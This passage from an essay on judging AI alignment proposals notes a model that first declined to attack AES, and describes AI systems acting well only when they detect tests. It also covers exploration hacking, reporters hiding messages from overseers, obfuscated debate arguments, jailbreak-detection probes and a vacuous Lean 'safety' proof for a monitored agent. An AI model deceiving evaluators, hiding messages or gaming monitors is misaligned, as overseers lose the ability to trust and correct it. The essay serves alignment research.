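But authors can often make conditional predictions. Suppose an author claims that a method of supervision will work even when the AI is much more capable than its supervisors. We can start testing this now by having a weak model supervise a somewhat stronger one, then widening the gap in steps. The author might predict that the share of missed errors will stay below 5 per cent at every step. If it rises steadily instead, the author has to explain why the method should recover when the gap is even wider. A good result would be less conclusive than a bad one, because the method could still fail at a gap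 nobody has tested.

Researchers can also build small models with deliberate flaws. They might train one model to pursue a hidden goal, leave another unmodified, and ask a detection method's author to say which is which. This is similar to Wood's blind trials, because the experimenters know the right answer and the author doesn't. Marks, an interpretability researcher who helped to run an "auditing game" of this kind, reports that plain semantic search, which finds text with a related meaning, did well. He took this as a sign that the task needed simpler tools than he had thought. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops naturally, but there is good reason to doubt a method that can't find planted flaws.

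Toy settings allow similar tests on even simpler systems. The author chooses the data, so they know exactly what a method should recover and can measure how much of it the method finds. An author who refuses all such tests without naming the property that sets the future machine apart is using the future as another form of "still settling".

### Research that doesn't start with a hypothesis

Another complaint is that plenty of good science never tests a hypothesis. eggsyntax had advised people with an apparent breakthrough, except in pure mathematics, to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions in advance, and run an experiment. In the comments, Charlie Steiner called this the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that scientists also build equipment, fit curves to data and explain existing results, and that a simpler theory can be valuable even if it predicts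 nothing new. Steiner would rather ask whether authors know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists.

Another commenter gave the example of Darwin's theory, which explained a huge range of existing observations and was useful long before biologists had modern ways of testing it. eggsyntax admitted the advice was imperfect, but suspected that if it allowed exceptions, readers who had been fooled would assume they were exceptions. The commenter who cited Darwin knew the opposite danger, having felt "crushed and humiliated" on recognising a project of their own in the essay's warning signs.

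Darwin said what would prove his theory wrong, which makes him a weaker example for critics of Popper than he seems. In *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that his theory would break down if anyone could show a complex organ that numerous slight modifications could not have produced. This is hard to show, but opponents know what to look for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by researchers at Google DeepMind, made the sounder point that neither Darwin nor Newton could have predicted what his theory would be good for. A reviewer can accept this and still ask what would count against the theory.

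Steiner's objection does succeed against the demand that every proposal include an experiment. A definition, a survey or a new instrument isn't true or false in the way a prediction is. But each has a purpose, and its author can say what would count as failing to serve it. A definition fails if two careful people apply it to the same model and disagree, and a tool fails if another works as well with fewer resources. Being falsifiable, as Popper demanded, isn't enough either. As one of eggsyntax's commenters noted, "There are 20 people in this classroom" is easy to test but isn't scientifically useful.

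### When passing a test looks suspicious

Alignment researchers worry about deceptive systems, which behave well during tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Navaie writes that passing a test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". If a failed test shows that a system is dangerous and a passed test suggests that it is hiding the danger, the worry seems as self-sealing as the value coherence index.

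Suppose that of 100 models, 70 are safe, 20 misbehave openly and 10 are deceptive, and that a test catches only the open misbehaviour. The 80 models that pass include all 10 deceptive ones. Passing raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 10 to 12.5 per cent, so Navaie's statement can be correct. But it also raises the chance that the model is safe, from 70 to 87.5 per cent. Passing would lower that chance only if unsafe models passed more often than safe ones, which might happen if a test were so strict that honest models occasionally failed and deceptive ones never did.

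Under probability theory, the two results also can't both be evidence of deception. If a pass makes deception more likely, a failure has to make it less likely. In the example, a model that fails is certainly not deceptive. Someone who becomes more convinced of deception whatever the result is making a mistake, even if the original worry was reasonable.

Someone who worries that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests can make the worry testable by predicting that its behaviour should get worse when experimenters interfere with that recognition. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers associated with awareness of being evaluated, and subtracted it. Measured misalignment rose from 0 to 8 per cent. If it had stayed at 0, the good score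 would have looked more genuine.

This result shows only that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, not that the model was pursuing a secret plan. A careful experimenter would also subtract a random pattern of the same size, in case any interference makes a model misbehave. Still, experiments like this are quite new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers could now study evaluation-aware behaviour in a way that was impossible a year earlier.

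Broad warnings are harder to test than broad promises. One dishonest model would refute the claim that a method makes every model honest, but no number of honest models would refute the claim that some future system will deceive its makers. Such warnings may well be right, and caution may be sensible before anyone can tell. But people who want their warning to count as a finding should say which systems will deceive, under which conditions and how often.

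### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team, for example, also named a test for the most popular method in their own field and reported that it failed. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which are very hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is trained to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry, or latent, would correspond to a concept the model was using, so that they could look for deception or harmful plans by checking which latents were active.

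In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why they had become uneasy about sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so nobody could check directly how well the method was working. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, the method should already let researchers do something new. The team tested it on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safeguards. For comparison they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

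The important test used 3,850 examples that differed from the training data, including jailbreaks the detectors had not been trained on. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts should depend less on accidental features of the training examples.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector using a single latent couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of example but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but said its probing results would not have been enough to justify this without similar failures elsewhere. It did not conclude that sparse autoencoders were useless, and found them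 helpful for noticing accidental differences in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not produce detectors that cope better with new data. In his view, the experiment tested the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. This is the difficulty Lakatos described, since a failed prediction shows only that something in a set of assumptions is wrong. A member of the team replied that such a large gap still counted against the autoencoders, whether they had missed the concept or the model had no such concept. Marks's point is fair, but the disagreement was productive because both sides could say exactly which assumption they doubted. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of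 a model's workings needed to change their views substantially.

Independent work mostly pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly believed promising results, only for the advantage to disappear once they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. The Google DeepMind team has since made such comparisons a rule, and now advises researchers to design new methods only after simple ones have failed.

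*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment much like Wood's removal of the prism. The researchers set core parts of the autoencoders to random values and left them untrained, yet scores on standard tests stayed competitive with those of fully trained versions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. This shows that the tests were poor at detecting real learning, not that trained autoencoders learn nothing. The researchers also built a toy setting in which they knew the true features. There, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, so the second figure alone would have given a misleadingly good impression of the method.

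Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) then audited the quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The most reliable measure was a variant of the probing test. In October, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. This is weak progress by Lakatos's standard, because the gain mostly disappeared on the broader test.

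Researchers still use the method, though. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a survey of the field in 2025, estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on it. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented a newer method that turns activations into ordinary text, and said that the older tools had taught the company a great deal but that their output was still complex. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

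Many supporters now claim only that sparse autoencoders help people form hypotheses about why a model behaves strangely. Retreating to this smaller claim is reasonable if they also say what would prove it wrong, such as investigators finding the causes just as quickly without an autoencoder.

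## The view that experts must try to break it

An author who chooses how to test their own proposal may choose a test it will pass. This needn't be dishonest, because people seldom think of the test that would defeat their own idea. Security researchers therefore want other people to look for failures, preferably people with a record of finding them.

### Why cryptographers distrust designers

In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998), the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, amateur or expert, can design a cipher that they can't break themselves, but that it is hard to design one that nobody else can break after years of trying. In *Schneier's Law*, he later traced a version of this observation to Charles Babbage in 1864. Schneier complained that designers validate their own ciphers by treating their failure to break them as evidence that they are unbreakable.

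Schneier was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week. He retold a friend's story about an amateur whose cipher the friend kept breaking. Each time, the amateur came back with a repaired version. Eventually the friend put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack. The friend told the amateur to take one and come back after finding the other two, but the amateur never returned.

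Good cryptographers don't have time to attack everything, so most ciphers by unknown designers never get attacked, and the lack of a known break isn't evidence that they're secure. Schneier told unknown designers to use standard notation, compare their cipher with earlier ones, and show why it resists each major attack in the literature. He also advised them to begin by breaking other people's ciphers. When someone presents a supposedly secure system, he asks what they have broken. This is fairer than asking for a degree, because an outsider without one can still break ciphers.

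### The NIST contest and the fall of SIKE

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that people use to agree on secret keys and sign documents online. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022) describe the contest in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process*. Designers submitted 82 candidates, and NIST published the 69 that met its requirements so that anyone could attack them. It kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to become standards and sent four others to a fourth round of study.

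One of those four was SIKE, which used a method of agreeing on a secret key from 2011. It entered the fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023). Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke it before the end of that month.

In SIKE, two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public elliptic curve. Each follows a secret route to another curve and publishes the destination. Alice then applies her route to Bob's destination, Bob applies his to Alice's, and both arrive at the same secret. To make this possible, each must also publish where their route sends two particular points.

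Castryck and Decru used these extra points to recover Bob's secret a digit or so at a time. They guessed the next digit and ran a long calculation. If the guess was right, the calculation ended in a kind of mathematical object that a wrong guess almost never produces. Testing each digit separately greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. A lock with nine digits has a billion combinations, but a thief who hears a click at each correct digit needs at most 90 tries.

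The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2022) demonstrated the attack in a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. On a single core of an ordinary processor, the code took less than five minutes to solve a challenge problem for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. It broke the lowest of SIKE's proposed security levels in under an hour and the highest in about 20 hours. The SIKE team now acknowledges on NIST's website that nobody should use SIKE. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Rainbow, another candidate and a third-round finalist, was also broken in 2022, by an attack that took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

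NIST can fairly count both cases as successes, since the contest was supposed to find such flaws before anyone depended on the schemes. But people had been studying SIKE's method for eleven years before the attack, which used a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Cryptographers had always been uneasy about the extra points, but apparently nobody had connected them to the theorem. Years of scrutiny are weak evidence of security if none of the reviewers knows the relevant mathematics.

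### Better attackers

AI systems have recently made this problem more obvious. HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST contest for digital signatures, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remain impractical to break.

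The same model also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first it declined to try, on the grounds that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and there was nothing easy to find. Human researchers may well reason the same way, so a design with a strong reputation may get fewer serious attacks than people assume.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and these systems had earned a good deal of trust that way. But they were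 no safer before the announcement, because the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

So surviving an attack is stronger evidence when the attackers are more skilled. Suppose half of all new ciphers are sound. If a team of attackers finds the flaw in 90 per cent of the unsound ones, a cipher that survives has a 91 per cent chance of being sound. If the team finds the flaw in only 10 per cent, the chance is just 53 per cent. Adding attackers helps less if they all had the same training, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. The invented proposal with three safety layers had this weakness too.

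Stronger attackers can also justify more trust in whatever survives their attacks. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing new standards. Green argues that, in the best case, people will gain real confidence in the mathematical problems behind those standards.

Someone still has to check that a claimed attack works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that checking is easy for a complete break, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtle speed-up is much harder to confirm. Anthropic's model found its AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Attacks on alignment proposals are usually even harder to check, since most are arguments rather than programs.

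### A contest for alignment proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, held an open contest on one alignment problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it might carry out, and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks just as good.

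To predict that video correctly, the system must have some internal information about the picture. The problem is to train an extra component, the reporter, that uses this information to truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

Training the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answer, does not ensure that it stays truthful in hard ones, because two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One, the direct translator, puts the system's information into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. They disagree only when the video fools people, and the training data contain no such cases. If people occasionally mislabel an easy case, the training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

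ARC's researchers approach this problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The builder then changes the method or gives it up. The breaker doesn't have to argue that the situation is likely, because ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case.

For the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the counterexamples it already had. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that handled all of them, so that only a new counterexample could defeat it. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea. Entrants could also win money for a novel counterexample.

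The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gave counterexamples to each family, including those that won prizes.

Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as reconstructing the first system's internal state. They expected truthful answers to carry more useful information than a human simulator's. ARC replied that a reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words, whatever the answers meant. Some entrants had anticipated this and restricted the wording or checked the answers for consistency. ARC then described a reporter that hides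 its message in answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. This second counterexample needed a substantial extra assumption, so ARC gave prizes to the proposals that withstood the first counterexample and only honourable mentions to those that didn't.

Another entrant wanted to penalise a reporter whose answers changed sharply when the system's internal state had changed only slightly. This would catch a human simulator that suddenly changes its answer once a thief becomes quick enough to escape the camera. But a system might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence would reverse its meaning while barely changing the internal state. Even a truthful reporter would then have to change its answer sharply.

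These exchanges give a way to measure progress on an unsolved problem, because a proposal is better if the breaker has to assume more to defeat it. ARC was still cautious about its verdicts, admitting to fuzzy judgement calls and warning that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign of low value. It was also surprised by how many entrants had independently arrived at the same ideas, most of which it had already considered.

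Critics can object that the breaker's scenarios are imaginary. Castryck and Decru recovered real keys, whereas ARC accepts that its scenarios may never occur in practice. An imaginary counterexample still refutes the claim that a proposal must work. An author who claims only that the proposal usually works can accept the counterexample, but must then show with experiments how often it works and on which systems.

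### Standing objections

The major known attacks are the standing objections to new ciphers, and Schneier told designers to answer each one. ARC's version was a list of nine features that make its problem hard. One was that an AI system may be able to predict what people will believe before it has worked out the truth. Entrants could either handle a feature or argue that it was impossible. The second option matters because a standing objection can be wrong.

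Sean Carroll, whose checklist for would-be revolutionaries appeared earlier, has suggested a similar test for anyone with a new theory of the universe. The test is to ask what ratio of hydrogen to helium the theory predicts for the early universe, and then how much deuterium and lithium. The standard theory explains these amounts very well, so a replacement has to explain them too. Until a new theory is detailed enough to do that, cosmologists needn't take it very seriously.

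There is no official list of such questions for alignment, but the difficulties in this and earlier sections suggest several.

| If a proposal relies on | its author should explain |
|---|---|
| Human judgements of the system's answers | Why the system would learn to be truthful, not to tell the judges what they already believe |
| Good behaviour in tests | Why a system that can recognise tests would behave the same way outside them |
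| Training in familiar situations | Why the system would keep the intended goal in unfamiliar ones |
| A score that the system tries to raise | What happens when the system finds a way to raise it without doing the job |
| One AI system supervising another | Why people can trust the supervisor |
| A checker that works on any AI system | How this fits with Agarwal's theorem that no such checker can exist |

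The second question would be hard to answer for the value coherence index, because a model could give perfectly consistent answers whenever it recognised a test. But an answer to one of these questions is usually another argument that someone has to judge, whereas a cosmologist can compare a predicted ratio with measurements. The list is most useful for identifying authors who haven't heard of the difficulty.

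### AI safety via debate

The supporters of one proposal have spent years answering a standing objection of this kind. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. A judge who couldn't answer a hard question alone might still be able to decide who had argued better, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The debaters also narrow the dispute. If one defends a long report, the other picks the chapter with the worst error, then the page, then the line, so the judge only has to check that line.

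In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, review what researchers have since learned about debate. In theory, if the debaters play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in a huge class called NEXP. This includes questions whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

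In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater with limited computing power can escape defeat by presenting an argument with a flaw that neither debater is able to find. If the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but has only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which step to dispute. The judge can't simply believe a debater who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about a sound argument. Christiano, who had helped to invent debate, also helped to publish this objection, the most serious one to the proposal.

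Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a first repair in 2023, doubly-efficient debate, whose rules let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. Their proof assumes that the honest debater can work through a complete argument for the right answer in a feasible number of steps, with human judgement where needed. That assumption is reasonable for some questions, but the repair doesn't help if an AI system knows an answer from training and can't derive it that way, which might happen.

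The same three researchers presented a second repair, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can then contest one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. A prover that also doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

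This version assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't greatly change the answer. The example badly violates this assumption. If the estimator gave each step 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the chance that the whole argument is sound would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. Buhl and colleagues explain that in unstable cases the rules produce no answer rather than a false one. But debate would be of little use if most important questions were unstable, and nobody yet knows how many are.

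Buhl and colleagues list further assumptions that any safety case based on debate would need. Human judgements must be reliable enough on the questions that reach the judge. The system must be used where a few mistakes can't cause great harm, which is why Buhl and colleagues restrict their example to an AI research assistant in a closed data centre. The developers must also rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The researchers have some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not consistently in other settings. Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet use debate to make a strong case for a system's safety.

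Seven years of work had therefore not shown that debate makes AI systems safe. But each repair came with a stated assumption that critics can attack next. For instance, someone could collect typical research questions and measure how many are stable. Irving helped to write the original proposal, both repairs and the safety case sketch, which is a reason for caution. A determined attack by outsiders would now be more useful than another repair by the same group.

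### When nobody can see how it fails

In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), Schneier described a client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day and the repaired version in two days. They broke the third version too, but the fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis in the contract, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought the client was in some ways worse off than at the start, because the first cipher was obviously weak, whereas the fourth came with a written analysis that would reassure buyers, and perhaps nobody would look at it closely again. He concluded that a standard review can prove that a system is insecure but can't prove that it is secure.

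Repeated attack and repair can produce good systems, and Schneier credited it with most of the good ones. But it removes the obvious flaws first and leaves the subtle ones, which matters most when few proposals are sound to begin with. If 1 alignment proposal in 100 is sound and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the flawed ones, about five out of six survivors will still be flawed. The real figures are unknown, but few people would say that most alignment proposals are sound, or that reviewers catch nearly every error.

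Alignment also has a difficulty that cryptography mostly lacked until recently. Some proposals are meant to control AI systems more capable than any human reviewer, and such a system might find a weakness that every reviewer missed, as Anthropic's model did with HAWK. Using today's strongest models as attackers should help, but a later model may be stronger again. The developer of a very powerful AI system also might not get a second attempt if a proposal fails, whereas NIST could drop SIKE after it was broken and continue with other candidates.

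"Nobody can see how it fails" is therefore a low bar for a proposal meant to protect people from such a system. Its author should also give a positive reason to think it works, as researchers try to do with the theory of debate, and explain why people could recover if that reason turned out to be wrong.

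## The view that only a machine-checked proof settles it

Some people think a safety claim deserves real confidence only when it comes with a machine-checked proof. Experts who try to find a flaw in a proposal and fail may have missed one, whereas a valid proof shows that the claim has none. Computers can now check proofs far too long for anyone to read.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI systems began to turn whole papers and textbooks into formal proofs.

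Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. It treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if it rains, the street gets wet" is a function that turns any proof that it is raining into a proof that the street is getting wet. To check a long proof, the computer confirms that the input to each function has the right type.

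A small program called the kernel does this checking. The rest of Lean, and any AI system that helped, only produce candidate proofs for the kernel to check. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel rejects an invalid proof from faulty automation, so nobody has to trust the automation. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and their own reading of the statement.

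The axioms are easy to inspect, because one command lists those a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. The list also shows whether an author has added another axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

The kernel has caused more trouble. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious bugs in it before 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), one update to Lean fixed three such bugs, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which one can prove any statement, true or false.

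Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who have criticised formal verification since the 1970s, emphasise these bugs in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They point out that the kernel accepted a widely publicised, invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and this is a serious objection. Their other objection, that users must trust the hidden reasoning of the LLM that produced an argument, fails because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model arrived at it.

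Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers. There are now 36, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so we always have to trust something, but mathematicians already trust set theory.

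### The Riemann hypothesis and the finite simple groups

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model Claude.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on his Xena blog eight days earlier.

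- **Is the formal statement the right one?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does the code prove that statement and no other?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an inert copy, so hidden malicious code couldn't interfere.

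Andrew Sutherland, who had demonstrated the attack on SIKE, also checked the proof. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. By comparison, Deolalikar's paper on P and NP had occupied about a dozen leading researchers for a week.

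Mathematicians knew the proof was correct well before they understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable account of the argument. By 22 November, Rubinstein's draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove, though his own checks of the Lean code had all succeeded.

This is the best argument for the view. Nobody had to judge Alpöge's style, his reputation or the role of an AI system, and the same files from an unknown author would have passed the same tests. But the tests could settle the matter so quickly because other people had already written the formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone could prove it, so Alpöge couldn't pick a convenient definition.

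Lean code can be pseudo-rigorous too. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, which holds Lean users' discussions, someone who had posted a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis admits to having rushed it out and treated it more like a sketch than a finished formalisation. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and to use the strictest checks.

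Formal checking can also correct work that experts have long accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its AI agents had turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors the agents met were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more substantial.

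The largest problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a 1986 proof containing a false claim, for which there is a counterexample. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong. Axiom repaired the argument with a new theorem. An ordinary error had survived for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, and a reviewer who relied on the field's reputation would have missed it.

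### Novelty, credit and the written argument

A proof checker has no access to a problem's history. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra and wrote that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. One result answered a long-standing question by showing that some group isn't "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler groups can't approximate it faithfully.

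Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (*Scientific American*, 6 August) that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier work in their paper, and blamed the publicity. The company later reworded its announcement. The theorem is still true and still an advance in group theory. But a reader of the original announcement would have overestimated how much of it was new, and a check in Lean couldn't have corrected that.

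In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. This one came with a Lean proof, but Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes a dispute over its origins, in which OpenAI denied all the allegations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster had written about his own progress with Alpöge hours before the announcement.

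A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case. An AI system that has to produce code that compiles can change the argument along the way, so compiling doesn't validate the written version. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls mistakes in stating a problem serious but is less concerned about differences in how a proof proceeds if the result stands (Cole, 2026, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*). He is right if readers need only the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the written method needs that checked as well.

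Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't contain its main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean files. Buzzard found that of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had files that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the Lean files always contained the main theorems, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily have assumed they did.

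### When the definition does all the work

Even a correctly checked main theorem may not mean what its author says. Buzzard gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the person writes "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, so nobody can prove it, which exposes the mistake.

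A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will go through. Suppose an author wants to prove that an AI agent is safe when a monitor blocks every action it flags. The author writes this:

```
variable {Action : Type}

def Safe (flagged : Action → Bool) (a : Action) : Prop :=
  flagged a = false

theorem guarded_agent_is_safe (flagged : Action → Bool)
    (a : Action) (allowed : flagged a = false) :
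    Safe flagged a :=
  allowed
```

The second block defines an action as safe if the monitor doesn't flag it. The theorem assumes that the monitor hasn't flagged an action and concludes that the action is safe. Lean accepts the one-word proof because the assumption and the conclusion are the same.

The author can now truthfully write "we have a machine-checked proof that every action our guarded agent takes is safe". But the theorem holds for every possible monitor, including one that never flags anything. Under that monitor, even an agent that deletes a hospital's records counts as "safe". The trick is easy to see with the substitution test. When "safe" is replaced with its definition, the theorem becomes "every action the monitor didn't flag is an action the monitor didn't flag".

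A theorem can also be empty because nothing can satisfy its assumptions. Suppose the value coherence index's author proves something about every model whose index lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the file accidentally declares the index to be a whole number. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers no models, and the author could prove anything about them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that such small slips can make a formal theorem vacuous.

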